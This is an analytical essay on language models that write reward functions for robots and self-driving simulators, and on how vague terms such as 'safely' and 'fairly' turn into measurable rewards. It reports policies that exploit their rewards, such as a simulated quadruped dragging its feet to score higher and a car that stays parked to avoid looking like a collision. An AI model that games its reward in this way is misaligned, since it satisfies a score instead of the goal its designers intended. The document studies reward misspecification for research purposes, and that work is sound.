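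Drawing more samples reduces the uncertainty slowly. By the bound that Richter and Papadakis use, if k samples agree, then with 95% confidence the probability that the next one will differ is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This is 26% for 10 samples and 17% for 16, the number of drafts in a round of Eureka. Reducing it to 1% takes about 300 samples. Even 300 agreeing samples are evidence only about what the model would write next, so sampling won't reveal the reading the author had in mind if the model never produces it.

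This matters for systems that ask the user a question only when samples differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model playing the user. On the incomplete descriptions, its success rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it reached on the original descriptions. The system never asked a question on the 32.3% of tasks where all the samples agreed on a wrong program.

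These are small Python functions, and the gaps in their descriptions are artificial. The gaps did much less harm when descriptions included example inputs and outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost at most 5 percentage points on each of the two collections that have them. Robot task descriptions rarely contain anything similar. Unlike ordinary programs, two drafts of a reward function can also lead to very different training results because of their weights alone. Such disagreement won't reveal a term that all the drafts lack.

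### Making defaults readable before they become code

Yu and colleagues' system, which came out a few months before Eureka, shows the user some of its defaults. One prompt has GPT-4 turn the user's instruction into a plain-English description of the movement by filling in a fixed template, and a second has it turn that description into reward code. A planner then works out the robot's movements from the reward in real time, so there is no policy to train.

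For the robot dog, the template has lines for the height and tilt of the body, its direction and speed, and the movement of each foot. Many of the blanks have preset numbers. One test instruction was "It's late in the afternoon, make the robot head towards the sunset." Yu and colleagues published the resulting code on the project's website. The code translates back into the template's lines as follows.

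| Line of the template | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the body | 0.3 m | Preset |
| Tilt, forwards and sideways | 0° | Preset |
| Direction | West | The instruction |
| Forward speed | 0.5 m/s | GPT-4 |
| Sideways speed | 0 m/s | Preset |
| Stepping rate of each foot | 2 per second | GPT-4 |
| Foot movement, up and forward | 0.1 m each | GPT-4 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | Half | GPT-4 |
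| Timing of the feet | Diagonal pairs together | GPT-4 |

The instruction specified only the direction. In their list of expected behaviour, Yu and colleagues say that the robot should face west, so walking there at 0.5 metres per second was GPT-4's reading of "head towards". That reading is reasonable, and a user who only wanted the robot to turn round could spot the problem in the description's line about speed. Two of the system's developers, Yu and Xia (2023), say in their blog post *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis* that the description is easier for users to interpret than the reward function.

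Users could also remove a default. When a user told the robot dog to stand on its back feet like a human, GPT-4 added a target height of 0.65 metres for the front paws. The user then told it to leave the paws' height to the controller.

The template also improved the rewards. Without it, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for an open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle. The full system had a clearly higher success rate than the alternatives on 11 of 17 tasks and about the same rate on the other 6.

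But a template shows only the defaults that it has a line for. This one has no line for noise, battery use or people nearby, and the prompt forbids GPT-4 to add lines. The template also hides the trade-offs between terms. Yu and colleagues chose the weights themselves to make the terms about the same size, and GPT-4 mostly adjusted the targets. A user who read every line of the description would still not know how much the robot would tilt to gain speed.

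Another gap appeared when Yu and colleagues moved from simulation to a physical robot arm, which couldn't perform the fast, skilful movements the planner had found. They wrote an extra reward term by hand that penalises high speeds and keeps the gripper open when it is away from objects. GPT-4 could not have supplied this term because it could only use the terms they had given it, and it would also have needed to know the arm's limits.

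### Which omissions defaults cover

Defaults work best for requirements that many authors share and that apply all the time. Examples include upright posture, low energy use, and smoothness, for which GPT-4 has added reward terms without being asked. Arbel and Hoffman found the same pattern in contracts, where defaults work better for normal terms than for unusual ones.

The defaults a model fills in tend to miss requirements that matter only in certain situations, or that are specific to one machine or one user. A model may have learned that motors overheat, but not the temperature at which a particular motor fails. It can't account for the user's neighbour working nights unless someone mentions it. Better models should miss fewer of the requirements that depend on the situation, because these often follow from general knowledge about it. When a fact appears in neither the training text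 nor the prompt, even a better model can only detect that something is missing and generate a question about it.

People who write prompts often leave out the same requirements that models miss by default. Only three of the 21 requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts were conditional, compared with more than half of the 39 that came from brainstorming and from models' mistakes.

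## What words such as "safely" and "fairly" become in a reward

A language model that writes reward code has to choose a measurement for a vague word such as "safely", and people can read that choice in the code. DrEureka, which includes a request for safe behaviour, is an example. A language model that judges written accounts of what the agent did, or a vision-language model that scores images, produces no formula for "safe" or "fair", so people have to infer what the word means in the reward from the scores and the resulting behaviour.

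### A language model as judge

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to judge an agent's behaviour. They gave it a prompt describing the task, the user's objective and what the agent did, and GPT-3 answered whether the behaviour met the objective. The agent received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

In some experiments, Kwon and colleagues used classic two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which each player picks one of two actions, giving four possible outcomes. They asked GPT-3, without giving it examples, which outcomes satisfied a named objective, and used its answers as rewards. The objectives were total welfare (the highest combined points), equality (the same points for both), Rawlsian fairness (as many points as possible for the worse-off player) and Pareto-optimality (neither player can gain without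 the other losing). In their version of Chicken, different outcomes satisfy different objectives.

| Points for the two players | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 and 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0 and 0 | No | Yes | No | No |

Someone who asks for a "fair" result could mean any of several things, including equality and total welfare. An agent rewarded for equality earns the maximum reward even if it leaves both players with nothing, and one rewarded for total welfare earns the maximum even if it takes three points out of four for itself.

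GPT-3 answered correctly 61% of the time when Kwon and colleagues named an objective in the prompt, and 19% when they only asked which options the players should select. They counted an answer as wrong if it included any wrong outcome. Agents trained with GPT-3 as the judge did better than GPT-3 itself, because an agent only has to learn one right outcome. The agents reached 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two objectives. GPT-3 was less accurate when Kwon and colleagues shuffled which actions led to which points, and they suspect it had partly memorized these famous games from its training text.

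The prompt also had GPT-3 define each objective before applying it. GPT-3 defined three correctly, but its definition of Rawlsian fairness was close to a different idea from game theory, the number of points a player can secure against a self-interested opponent. In Chicken that number is 1, which points to the 1–3 split that Rawlsian fairness rules out. Kwon and colleagues marked the definition as partly correct.

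The prompts never used "fairness" alone, so the experiment doesn't show which definition GPT-3 would have given. They were unfinished sentences such as "Rawlsian fairness is", a format that encourages a single definition, and a user would probably get one with no hint that others exist. But the definition would at least be in writing, so the user could object to it before training starts.

### Terms taught by example

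The meaning of some vague terms depends more on the person than on any definition. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a student might reject offers below 30% as unfair, while a wealthier person might reject offers below 60%. GPT-3 could learn such a threshold from ten labelled offers, or from a single offer with a short explanation. With a single offer and no explanation, its accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower.

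Kwon and colleagues also trained an agent called Alice to divide books, hats and balls with a partner, Bob, in a particular negotiating style. They defined each style but did not give GPT-3 the definitions. A "competitive" Alice gets more points than Bob, a "push-over" gets fewer, a "stubborn" one keeps repeating a proposal, and a "versatile" one never makes the same proposal twice. GPT-3 was given only three sample negotiations per style, each with a yes or no and a brief reason. It labelled new negotiations correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a small model trained on the same three samples. Alice met the definition 80% of the time when GPT-3 supplied the reward and 84% when the definition did.

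The word "stubborn" seems to have mattered less than the explanations attached to the samples. Replacing it with synonyms, including the rare "froward", lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 97% to 91%, while varying or removing the explanations lowered it to 79%.

These figures measure agreement with the private definitions, which are only rough substitutes for the words' ordinary meanings. Kwon and colleagues introduce versatility with the example of a new employee who wants to negotiate a salary while building a good relationship with the company. But under their definition, Alice would count as versatile if she made many different offers, even if all of them were insulting.

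The user study by Kwon and colleagues avoids this problem because the users supplied the meaning. Ten people each chose a style, sometimes in their own words, such as "polite" or "ambitious", then labelled and explained three sample negotiations. The researchers trained one agent on those labels and another on the reversed labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated the first agent 3.72 and the second 1.56 for how well it matched their chosen style. This is good evidence that three examples can convey the direction of a vague term, but weaker evidence that they convey the details, since the only comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite.

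### Scoring distance from a crash

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to score images of a humanoid against phrases such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", which describe something a camera can see. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *LORD* that "drive safely" describes no such recognisable state, because there are endless ways to drive safely. A picture of a car in its lane could show a careful driver or one who is about to crash.

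A collision is much easier to recognise, so LORD rewards distance from one:

r = 1 − cosine similarity(observation, "a collision is happening")

If the similarity is 0.25, the reward for that step is 0.75. If the similarity rises to 0.35 as the car gets closer to another car, the reward drops to 0.65.

Ye and colleagues tested this in Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator in which the agent chooses when to change lane or speed. They built versions that score a single image, a video of the last 30 frames, or a text. For the first two, they replaced the simulator's coloured rectangles with realistic cars and changed the goal to "White car collides with a blue car." For the text version, a program calculates how soon the car would hit each neighbour and writes a sentence about any collision that would happen soon enough. A language model then compares that text with the goal.

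To check whether the reversal helped, Ye and colleagues also trained cars on the desired goal, "White car drives safely" or its equivalent for text, using similarity to that goal as the reward. All the cars trained in the same four-lane traffic. Each then had 17 test runs there and 17 in each of two denser five-lane settings. A run succeeded if the car lasted 30 steps without a crash. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of successful runs. Its last row is a baseline that gives a fixed reward for each step survived and uses no wording.

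| Observation | Goal in the reward | Training traffic | Denser | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Collision | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Image | Driving safely | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Video | Collision | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Video | Driving safely | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Text | Collision | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Text | Driving safely | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| None | None (fixed reward) | 17 | 15 | 9 |

The collision goal never did worse than the safety goal, and it did clearly better in the densest traffic. But the fixed reward did nearly as well as the collision goal except in the densest traffic with video. One likely reason is that 1 minus the similarity is almost always positive, so LORD also rewards the car for every step it survives. Scoring images against "drives safely" did worse than using no words, which supports Ye and colleagues' complaint about the phrase more strongly than it supports their replacement.

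The text version also tests language less than it appears to, because its sentences mention only collisions and the time left before them. "Safe" was therefore defined by a hand-written formula before any model compared the words.

In the training traffic, the LORD cars drove 68% to 75% as far as a car with a hand-written reward for speed. When Ye and colleagues added that speed reward to the text version of LORD, the car drove 36% farther and succeeded in 16 runs instead of 17.

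### Pairing a bad outcome with a good one

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, tried LORD's reward in CARLA, a more realistic simulator of whole towns where the car steers, accelerates and brakes freely. The car averaged 0.08 km/h during training and completed none of the ten test routes. Standing still was a sensible way to earn this reward, because a parked car seldom looks like a collision. In Highway-env the car apparently could not stop, and even with the fixed reward it covered two-thirds as much distance as the car rewarded for speed. With an added speed reward, the LORD car averaged 18.1 km/h in CARLA and crashed in 92% of training episodes.

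Asking for safety directly didn't help. When Rocamonde and colleagues used "a car is driving safely" as the target, their method produced a car that averaged 0.15 km/h.

VLM-RL scores each image against a good outcome, "the road is clear with no car accidents", and a bad one, "two cars have collided with each other on the road":

score = 0.5 × similarity to the good outcome − 0.5 × similarity to the bad outcome

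The system rescales scores between −0.03 and 0 to a range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the result by the maximum speed to get a target speed. If the similarities are 0.20 and 0.23, the score is −0.015, halfway along the range, so the car should drive at half its maximum speed. The reward rises as the car's speed gets closer to the target. Huang and colleagues multiply this speed term by hand-written terms for staying near the middle of the lane, pointing along the road and not swerving, so a very poor value on any of them removes most of the reward.

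The resulting car completed 93% of the test routes, compared with 67% for LORD with the speed reward. It still crashed in 68% of training episodes, but it also drove more than twice as far per episode.

The car completed 77% of the routes when the score included only the bad outcome, and 75% when it included only the good one. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues, who found the desired goal much worse, because the good outcome here is a clear road without accidents, which is visible to a camera, and "safely" no longer appears. The hand-written terms also determine much of the driving, whichever phrase sets the speed.

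The same phrases also produced different rewards depending on the size of the CLIP model. During one side collision, the smallest model's score hardly moved, while the largest model's dropped sharply. A car trained with the second-largest model averaged about 2 km/h, whereas one trained with the next size down was the fastest of the four and crashed the most.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, kept this pair of phrases and had a second model, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, add to them during training. When a detector finds a person, a two-wheeler or an animal in the front camera image, Qwen3-VL writes a sentence about the danger, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then uses that sentence as another description of a bad outcome. Qwen3-VL can adapt ten sample descriptions from Huang and colleagues or write its own.

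They tested the system in CARLA traffic with added pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and retrained the older systems there. DriveVLM-RL completed 57% of the test routes, VLM-RL 40% and LORD none. DriveVLM-RL collided more often than VLM-RL, 0.20 times per episode against 0.10, but at a lower average speed, 1.75 km/h against 10.09 km/h. The extra sentences seem to have taught the car to slow down near danger more than to avoid collisions.

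Most of that success disappeared in four unfamiliar towns, where DriveVLM-RL completed 5.8% of routes and VLM-RL completed 6.8%. A car trained with a hand-written reward for smooth driving completed 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL still had the gentlest collisions in every town.

### What "not colliding" leaves out

In these systems, "drive safely" has become some version of "don't collide", and the wording can determine whom the car avoids. Huang and colleagues retrained VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL without a penalty for collisions, and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. VLM-RL's phrases mention only car accidents and collided cars. Its car hit other vehicles in 17% of episodes late in training, compared with 23% for DriveVLM-RL. But it hit people on foot or on two wheels about 608 times during training, compared with about 476 times for DriveVLM-RL, with wide variation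 between runs. A literal reading of the phrases would produce this pattern, but the systems also differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

VLM-RL's phrases don't mention the edge of the road either. When Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of a car leaving the road, its similarity to both the good and the bad outcome fell, and the combined score stayed roughly flat. Only the hand-written lane terms penalised the car. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that LORD doesn't cover running red lights or driving in the emergency lane, and they suggest adding a phrase for each, though this would only cover dangers that somebody thinks to list.

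No phrase specifies a following distance, so a car driving at full speed two metres behind a lorry still meets a requirement to avoid collisions. The reward does fall in Ye and colleagues' plots as a car gets closer to the one ahead, so it discourages tailgating to some extent, but nobody chose the distance at which this starts.

Comfort is missing too. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passengers would like, so for a moment they aren't sure the driver has seen the danger. There is no accident, but the ride frightens them. The researchers consider measuring this with surveys or by whether people use the service again, and conclude that "passenger experience" is itself poorly defined.

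LORD's motionless car shows what happens when a reward leaves out progress, and the obvious fix is to reward each bit of the route completed. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi that always stops halfway would then earn the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though they would much rather use the second taxi.

### Reading the meaning of "safe" off a reward

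Knox and colleagues' indifference-point test shows how much risk a reward makes acceptable. Suppose a reward gives +1 per kilometre, −50 per collision and nothing for staying parked. A car that drives D kilometres per collision earns D − 50 points over that distance. At D = 50 it earns the same as a parked car, so this reward makes driving worthwhile for any car that crashes less than once every 50 kilometres. Whoever wrote the reward may have thought of −50 as a severe penalty, but one crash every 50 kilometres is easier to judge.

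If a reward gives points for driving and subtracts points for collisions, the car scores more by staying parked once its collision rate passes a certain level. Training can produce a car safer than that level, because fewer collisions always mean more points.

For more complicated rewards, the test compares the total reward G for arriving, for crashing halfway and for staying parked. It finds the probability of success p at which driving and parking are worth the same:

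G(parked) = p × G(arriving) + (1 − p) × G(crashing)

There are then p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ended in it. Multiplying by the length of a trip gives kilometres per collision:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

One published reward subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a 40-metre trip loses about 31 points in time and acceleration penalties, crashing halfway loses about 2,340, and staying parked until time runs out loses 120. Driving and parking therefore score equally when p, the chance of completing the trip without a crash, is about 0.96, or 25 successful trips per crash. Because each trip is only 40 metres, this works out to one collision every 1.02 kilometres. The penalty for waiting also lowers the standard of safety by making parking less attractive.

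This was the strictest of the nine hand-written driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test. The second strictest allows a collision every 0.11 kilometres. The other seven give a car more points for crashing halfway than for never leaving, although one of them comes from a racing game and was not meant for real roads. In another of the seven, driving at 60 km/h adds 600 points per second and hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100. A car would still learn to avoid pedestrians under that reward, because a crash ends the trip and stops the points, but it would never learn that some trips are too dangerous to start.

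Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. They roughly estimated that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives about 2,000 kilometres per collision, assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. A sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 kilometres per collision. A car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

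One practical reason for lenient penalties is that a car just starting to learn crashes constantly. Under a realistic penalty, its best option may be not to drive, in which case it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this, both of which still require someone to decide the true penalty: starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

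LORD doesn't reward distance, so a car parked on a clear road gets about as much reward as one that drives well for the same length of time. Driving safely therefore has no clear advantage over staying parked, which is consistent with the car barely moving in CARLA.

A yes-or-no judge like Kwon and colleagues' GPT-3 can't express a standard such as one collision per 100,000 kilometres with one answer per trip, even if it interprets "safe" correctly. Suppose it gives 1 to a trip that arrives and 0 to one that crashes. The equation then reduces to p = G(parked), and the judge can only give a parked car 0 or 1. If it gives 0, driving is worthwhile however often the car crashes, and if it gives 1, driving is never worthwhile. For VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, an author would have to record the total rewards of real runs, because the image scores can't be worked out from the formula alone.

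Knox and colleagues also suggest choosing the standard before writing the reward, by expressing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, its measure of what small reductions in the risk of death are worth, at $11.6 million. A reward that paid $1 per kilometre and charged $11.6 million per death would make driving worthwhile if it caused fewer than one death per 11.6 million kilometres. People could debate whether that death rate is acceptable, but it is hard to have the same debate about a cosine similarity.

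The same calculation works for comfort, with hard braking in place of a crash. If the reward has no term for braking, it sets no limit on the number of emergency stops per kilometre.

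## Adding a safety clause to the description

When a reward lacks a term its author wants, such as one for gentle braking, the simplest remedy is to ask the language model for it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *DrEureka* with GPT-4 on physical robots. They added a safety clause, a few sentences about moving safely and steadily, to each task description. They published the clauses, the reward code GPT-4 wrote in response, and one comparison in which they left the clause out.

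DrEureka builds on Eureka and aims at sim-to-real transfer, in which a policy is trained entirely in simulation and then run on a real robot. It has three tasks. The Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, has to run at 2 metres per second, a robot hand has to turn a cube in its palm, and the Go1 has to balance on a yoga ball.

### Why simulated scores favour rewards without safety terms

Eureka keeps the highest-scoring candidate reward in each round. This works well if the robot never leaves the simulator, where a leg can scrape along the ground for hours without damage. Ma and colleagues observe that a policy can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on torque, the turning force at a joint, discourages such policies and so tends to lower the score. The search therefore moves towards rewards without safety terms over successive rounds.

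The fitness functions for the three tasks do not prevent this. Each one adds up a score over all the steps of a run.

| Task | Score for one step |
|---|---|
| Running | exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed |
| Turning the cube | The cube's rotation speed, counted only up to 0.25 radians per second |
| Balancing on the ball | 1, so longer runs score more |

None of them measures torque, smoothness or posture.

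*Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated robot that rolls injured people over. The researchers removed one reward term at a time and retrained the robot. Without the penalty on force, it earned a higher raw reward by pushing much harder. Without the penalty on jerky movement, it finished the task less often and could change its force instantly, which can injure a patient. The safety measurements stayed about the same in that case, so even a score that included them would not have shown this danger.

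### A clause or a penalty added afterwards

Another option is to let Eureka find a reward as usual and then subtract penalties for unsafe behaviour. Ma and colleagues object that somebody would have to define the penalties by hand, and that the penalties might not suit the rest of the reward, since Eureka would have chosen the reward's weights without them. If a torque penalty outweighs everything else, for example, the robot does best by hardly moving.

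Their alternative changes only the text. Eureka takes the simulator's code, M, and the task description, l_task:

Eureka(M, l_task)

DrEureka adds the safety clause, l_safety:

Eureka(M, l_task + l_safety)

The plus sign just joins two pieces of text, and the fitness function does not change. GPT-4 can now write safety terms into its drafts from the start and rescale them between rounds, and each training run tests them together with the task terms. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that GPT-4 can balance all the terms this way, even if they interact in more complicated ways than addition.

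The objection about weights is the stronger of the two objections to added penalties, because someone who writes a safety clause also has to decide what counts as safe, and writing penalties by hand need not be much work. *SLAC* (2025) used the same safety reward for all its real-robot tasks, penalising large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. Ma and colleagues compared their clause with having no clause, so their results don't show whether it works better than penalties like these.

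A training algorithm can also adjust a penalty's weight, raising it when the robot breaks a safety limit too often. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for a robot arm. On one task, removing the adjustable weight raised the success rate to 68% but lowered the rate of safe successes to 46%. An adjustable weight addresses much of the concern that a penalty will be too strong or too weak, but someone still has to define what the penalty measures.

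### The running robot

In the short description of the running task, Ma and colleagues tell GPT-4 to make the Go1 run forward at exactly 2.0 metres per second. In the full version, they add that the policy will run on a real robot, so it should be as steady and stable as possible and change its actions as little as possible between steps. They also ask for a level torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, and for legs that move smoothly and stay within their joint limits.

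They trained policies with the final reward from each version.

| Description | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety clause | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without it | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

Without the safety clause, the simulated robot ran while dragging three feet and a hip on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The fitness function ranks the dragging policy, which fails on hardware, above the one trained with the clause. If each robot held its average simulated speed, the dragging policy would score exp(−0.17²/0.25), or 0.89 per step, and the other would score exp(−0.3²/0.25), or 0.70. If both rewards had been candidates in the same search, Eureka would have kept the one that produced the dragging policy. The clause helped by changing the rewards GPT-4 proposed, but the search still selected whichever of them brought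 the robot closest to 2 metres per second, however weak its safety terms were.

The two final rewards compare as follows. Each error is the distance from the target.

| Requirement | Reward without the clause | Reward with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 2 m/s | exp(−(speed error)²/2) | exp(−speed error) |
| Small changes in action | −0.25 × change in action | exp(−0.1 × change in action) |
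| Slow turning of the body | −0.25 × rotation speed | None |
| Torso height of 0.34 m | None | exp(−5 × height error) |
| Level torso | None | exp(−5 × orientation error) |
| Joints within their limits | None | 0 if any joint is past its limit, otherwise 1 |
| Combining the terms | Add | Multiply |

Even without the clause, GPT-4 added two sensible defaults, for smooth actions and slow turning, but neither prevents dragging. The turning penalty depends on how fast the torso rotates, not how far it tilts, so it is zero for a robot that leans at a constant angle.

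To see how the reward with the clause works, suppose the robot runs at 1.8 metres per second with its torso 0.02 metres from the target height. Its orientation error is 0.05, a tilt of about 3 degrees, its action changes by 1, and all its joints are within their limits. The reward for that step is

e^(−0.2) × e^(−0.1) × e^(−0.25) × 1 × e^(−0.1) = e^(−0.65) ≈ 0.52

Multiplying the terms adds their exponents, and an error of 2 centimetres in height lowers the reward as much as an error of 0.1 metres per second in speed. The clause gives targets for height and speed but not their relative weight. GPT-4 set that weight when it chose the factor of 5, and it added a comment that height should count more.

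Suppose a robot drags itself along at 1.83 metres per second, with its torso 0.15 metres too low and an orientation error of 0.3 (both posture figures are invented). Ignoring changes in action, the reward with the clause gives e^(−2.42), or about 0.09, for each step. A level robot at the same speed would get 0.84, and even a level robot standing still would get 0.14. In the reward without the clause, the speed term is 0.99 for both moving robots, and no other term depends on their posture.

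Apart from speed, every term in the reward GPT-4 wrote from the description with the clause corresponds to something Ma and colleagues asked for. The reward has no torque penalty, although the paper gives one as its example of a safety term. Human engineers had already written a reward for this robot that penalises torque, collisions and sudden joint acceleration. The clause doesn't mention any of these, and GPT-4 didn't add them.

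### The cube

For the robot hand, Ma and colleagues asked for the cube to rotate as many times as possible while staying in the palm. They also asked for a smooth, steady policy that kept the fingers near their starting positions. They wrote that "for safety" the cube should turn at around 0.25 radians per second, but that it could turn faster.

GPT-4's reward for rotation is the rotation speed ω itself up to 0.25. Above that, it is

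0.25 + (1 − e^(0.25 − ω))

| Rotation speed (radians per second) | GPT-4's rotation reward | Fitness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

The reward keeps rising past 0.25, at first just as steeply as before, and then flattens out towards 1.25. It therefore encourages faster turning, which the description only permitted. The code also caps the rotation reward at 2.5, but the formula can never reach that cap.

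In their caption for this prompt, Ma and colleagues write that the policy "is not explicitly rewarded for rotating faster than this". They attribute the faster turning they saw to an indirect benefit of stability. The caption matches the fitness function, which is flat above 0.25, but not the reward code they printed. On the real hand, the best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, or about 0.47 radians per second.

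According to the caption, the limit was there to deal with extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed that the simulator sometimes produced. "For safety" therefore had little to do with harm to the hand or to anyone nearby. GPT-4 didn't have this information, because the prompt doesn't mention the faulty readings.

The final reward also omits another of the requests, smooth finger movements. It has terms only for rotation, keeping the cube in place, not dropping it and the position of the fingers. The fitness function doesn't measure smoothness either, so the search wouldn't favour a draft for including it. Near the top of the code, GPT-4 also defined a coefficient of −2.5 for an "angular velocity penalty", but no later line uses it. Someone who skimmed the list of constants could easily think the code penalises fast rotation.

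The language model turned the request not to drop the cube into a penalty of 5 points, which equals the rotation reward for about 11 steps at 0.5 radians per second. The human-written reward subtracts 10 points for a drop. Its rotation reward never exceeds about 0.31 per step, so a drop cancels out at least 32 steps of rotation. On the real hand, the human-designed policy and DrEureka's best policy both held the cube for the full 20 seconds. The average across DrEureka's policies was 16.3 seconds.

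### The yoga ball

The yoga ball clause is less specific about posture and more general about safety. Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance, and to penalise "actions that are unsafe or infeasible". They also asked for small penalties on jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors, and advised a scale of about 0.00001 for any torque term.

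In the final code, unsafe or infeasible actions became two penalties:

−1 × average change in action − 0.3 × average size of action

An action here is a target position for each joint. The second penalty therefore discourages commands that move the joints far, but that distance is only loosely related to how hard the motors work. Despite the advice about torque, GPT-4 included no term for torque or joint limits.

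The task terms are also less strict than they appear. The height term gives at least 1.5 points whenever the centre of the robot's body is at or above the top of the ball, so a robot lying flat on the ball would earn this. The balance term is 2 × e^(−d/5), averaged over the feet, where d is a foot's distance in metres from the top of the ball. It gives 1.92 points at 0.2 metres and 1.81 at 0.5 metres. The reward is therefore close to a constant reward for staying on the ball, minus the two action penalties.

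Revising the reward to raise the task score did not remove the smoothness penalty in this task. In the published example of GPT-4 revising its own code, the penalty's weight rose from 0.1 in the first draft to 0.5 in the second, and the average task score during training rose from 115 to 407. The final version has a weight of 1. Jerky commands probably make the robot fall off the ball, so smoother movement would also lengthen runs and raise the score. However, GPT-4 also changed the height term between the first two drafts, so the heavier penalty may not have caused the improvement.

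It is also debatable whether GPT-4 kept the penalty small. By the end of training with the second draft, the penalty was cancelling about 32% of the points from height and balance. "Small" is vague, so GPT-4 had to choose a number for it.

In the lab, the robot stayed on a real yoga ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, on a leash that a person held level so that it gave no upward support. Outdoors, it stayed on for more than four minutes. The result is impressive for a task with no existing reward to copy, but Ma and colleagues did not train a version without the clause, so it is unclear how much the clause contributed.

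### How much the comparison can establish

DrEureka tests a safety clause only on the running task, and the test removes two things at once: a general request for steady, stable behaviour on a real robot, and a list of specific requirements, including a number for the torso height. The reward written without the clause already penalised abrupt changes in action, and the terms it lacked were the ones on the list. The specific requirements therefore probably account for most of the clause's effect. A third version of the description, with only the general request, would have tested this.

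If that is right, GPT-4 included a height term because someone had asked for one and supplied the height, which makes the result less surprising. The human-written reward for the same robot already penalised errors in height and orientation, joints past their limits and changes in action, and the safety clause lists all four. Ma and colleagues' statement that DrEureka works without human supervision is therefore fair for the formulas and weights, but not for the list of requirements, which people supplied.

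The comparison also uses only one final reward for each description. Ma and colleagues trained three policies per reward from different random starts, so the published margins of error include random variation in training and testing but not in what GPT-4 writes. Wang and colleagues found in their grid worlds that rewards written from the same prompt can differ greatly. GPT-4 had added a posture term by default for Eureka's humanoid, so a second search without the clause might have produced one for the Go1 too.

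Another gap involves domain randomisation, which means training a policy in simulations with varied friction, mass and other physical properties. Policies trained this way usually work better on a real robot. With the clause, the Go1 averaged 1.66 metres per second on hardware with GPT-4's randomisation and 1.21 without any. Ma and colleagues tested the reward written without the clause only in the unvaried simulator. Randomisation might have made that reward usable, since a dragging gait that works at one level of friction may fail at others.

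A reward with safety terms didn't guarantee safe behaviour either. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the reward from the full description but had GPT-4 choose the randomisation without information about which conditions the policy could handle. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved in jerky and dangerous ways on the real robot, and many immediately set off the cut-out that protects its motors. The same reward had produced a steady run under better conditions.

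Still, the difference between 1.21 and 0.0 metres per second is large, and the dragging gait closely matches the missing terms. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a description can determine whether a robot works outside the simulator, but much weaker evidence that a general request for safety would be enough.

### General wording with newer models

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, tested an almost entirely general safety clause. They had o4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, write cost functions that return 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The clause told the model to be "a little more conservative" than the written safety rule and to count near-violations as unsafe. Training treats the cost as a constraint rather than subtracting it from the reward.

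In one task, a robot pushes a box around hazards and pillars. Under the rule, coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar is unsafe. After each draft of the code, Xue and colleagues reported what share of known safe states it had marked as unsafe. They wanted this share to be between 10% and 30%.

| Draft | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe states marked unsafe |
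|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

In its first draft, the model described its rules as conservative but left the hazard distance at exactly 0.3 metres. It added a margin only to the pillar rule, for which the description gave no distance. In a walking task with a speed limit of 2.3415, however, the model set the limit 5% lower in its first draft, then increased the margin to 15% in response to feedback about unsafe states it had missed.

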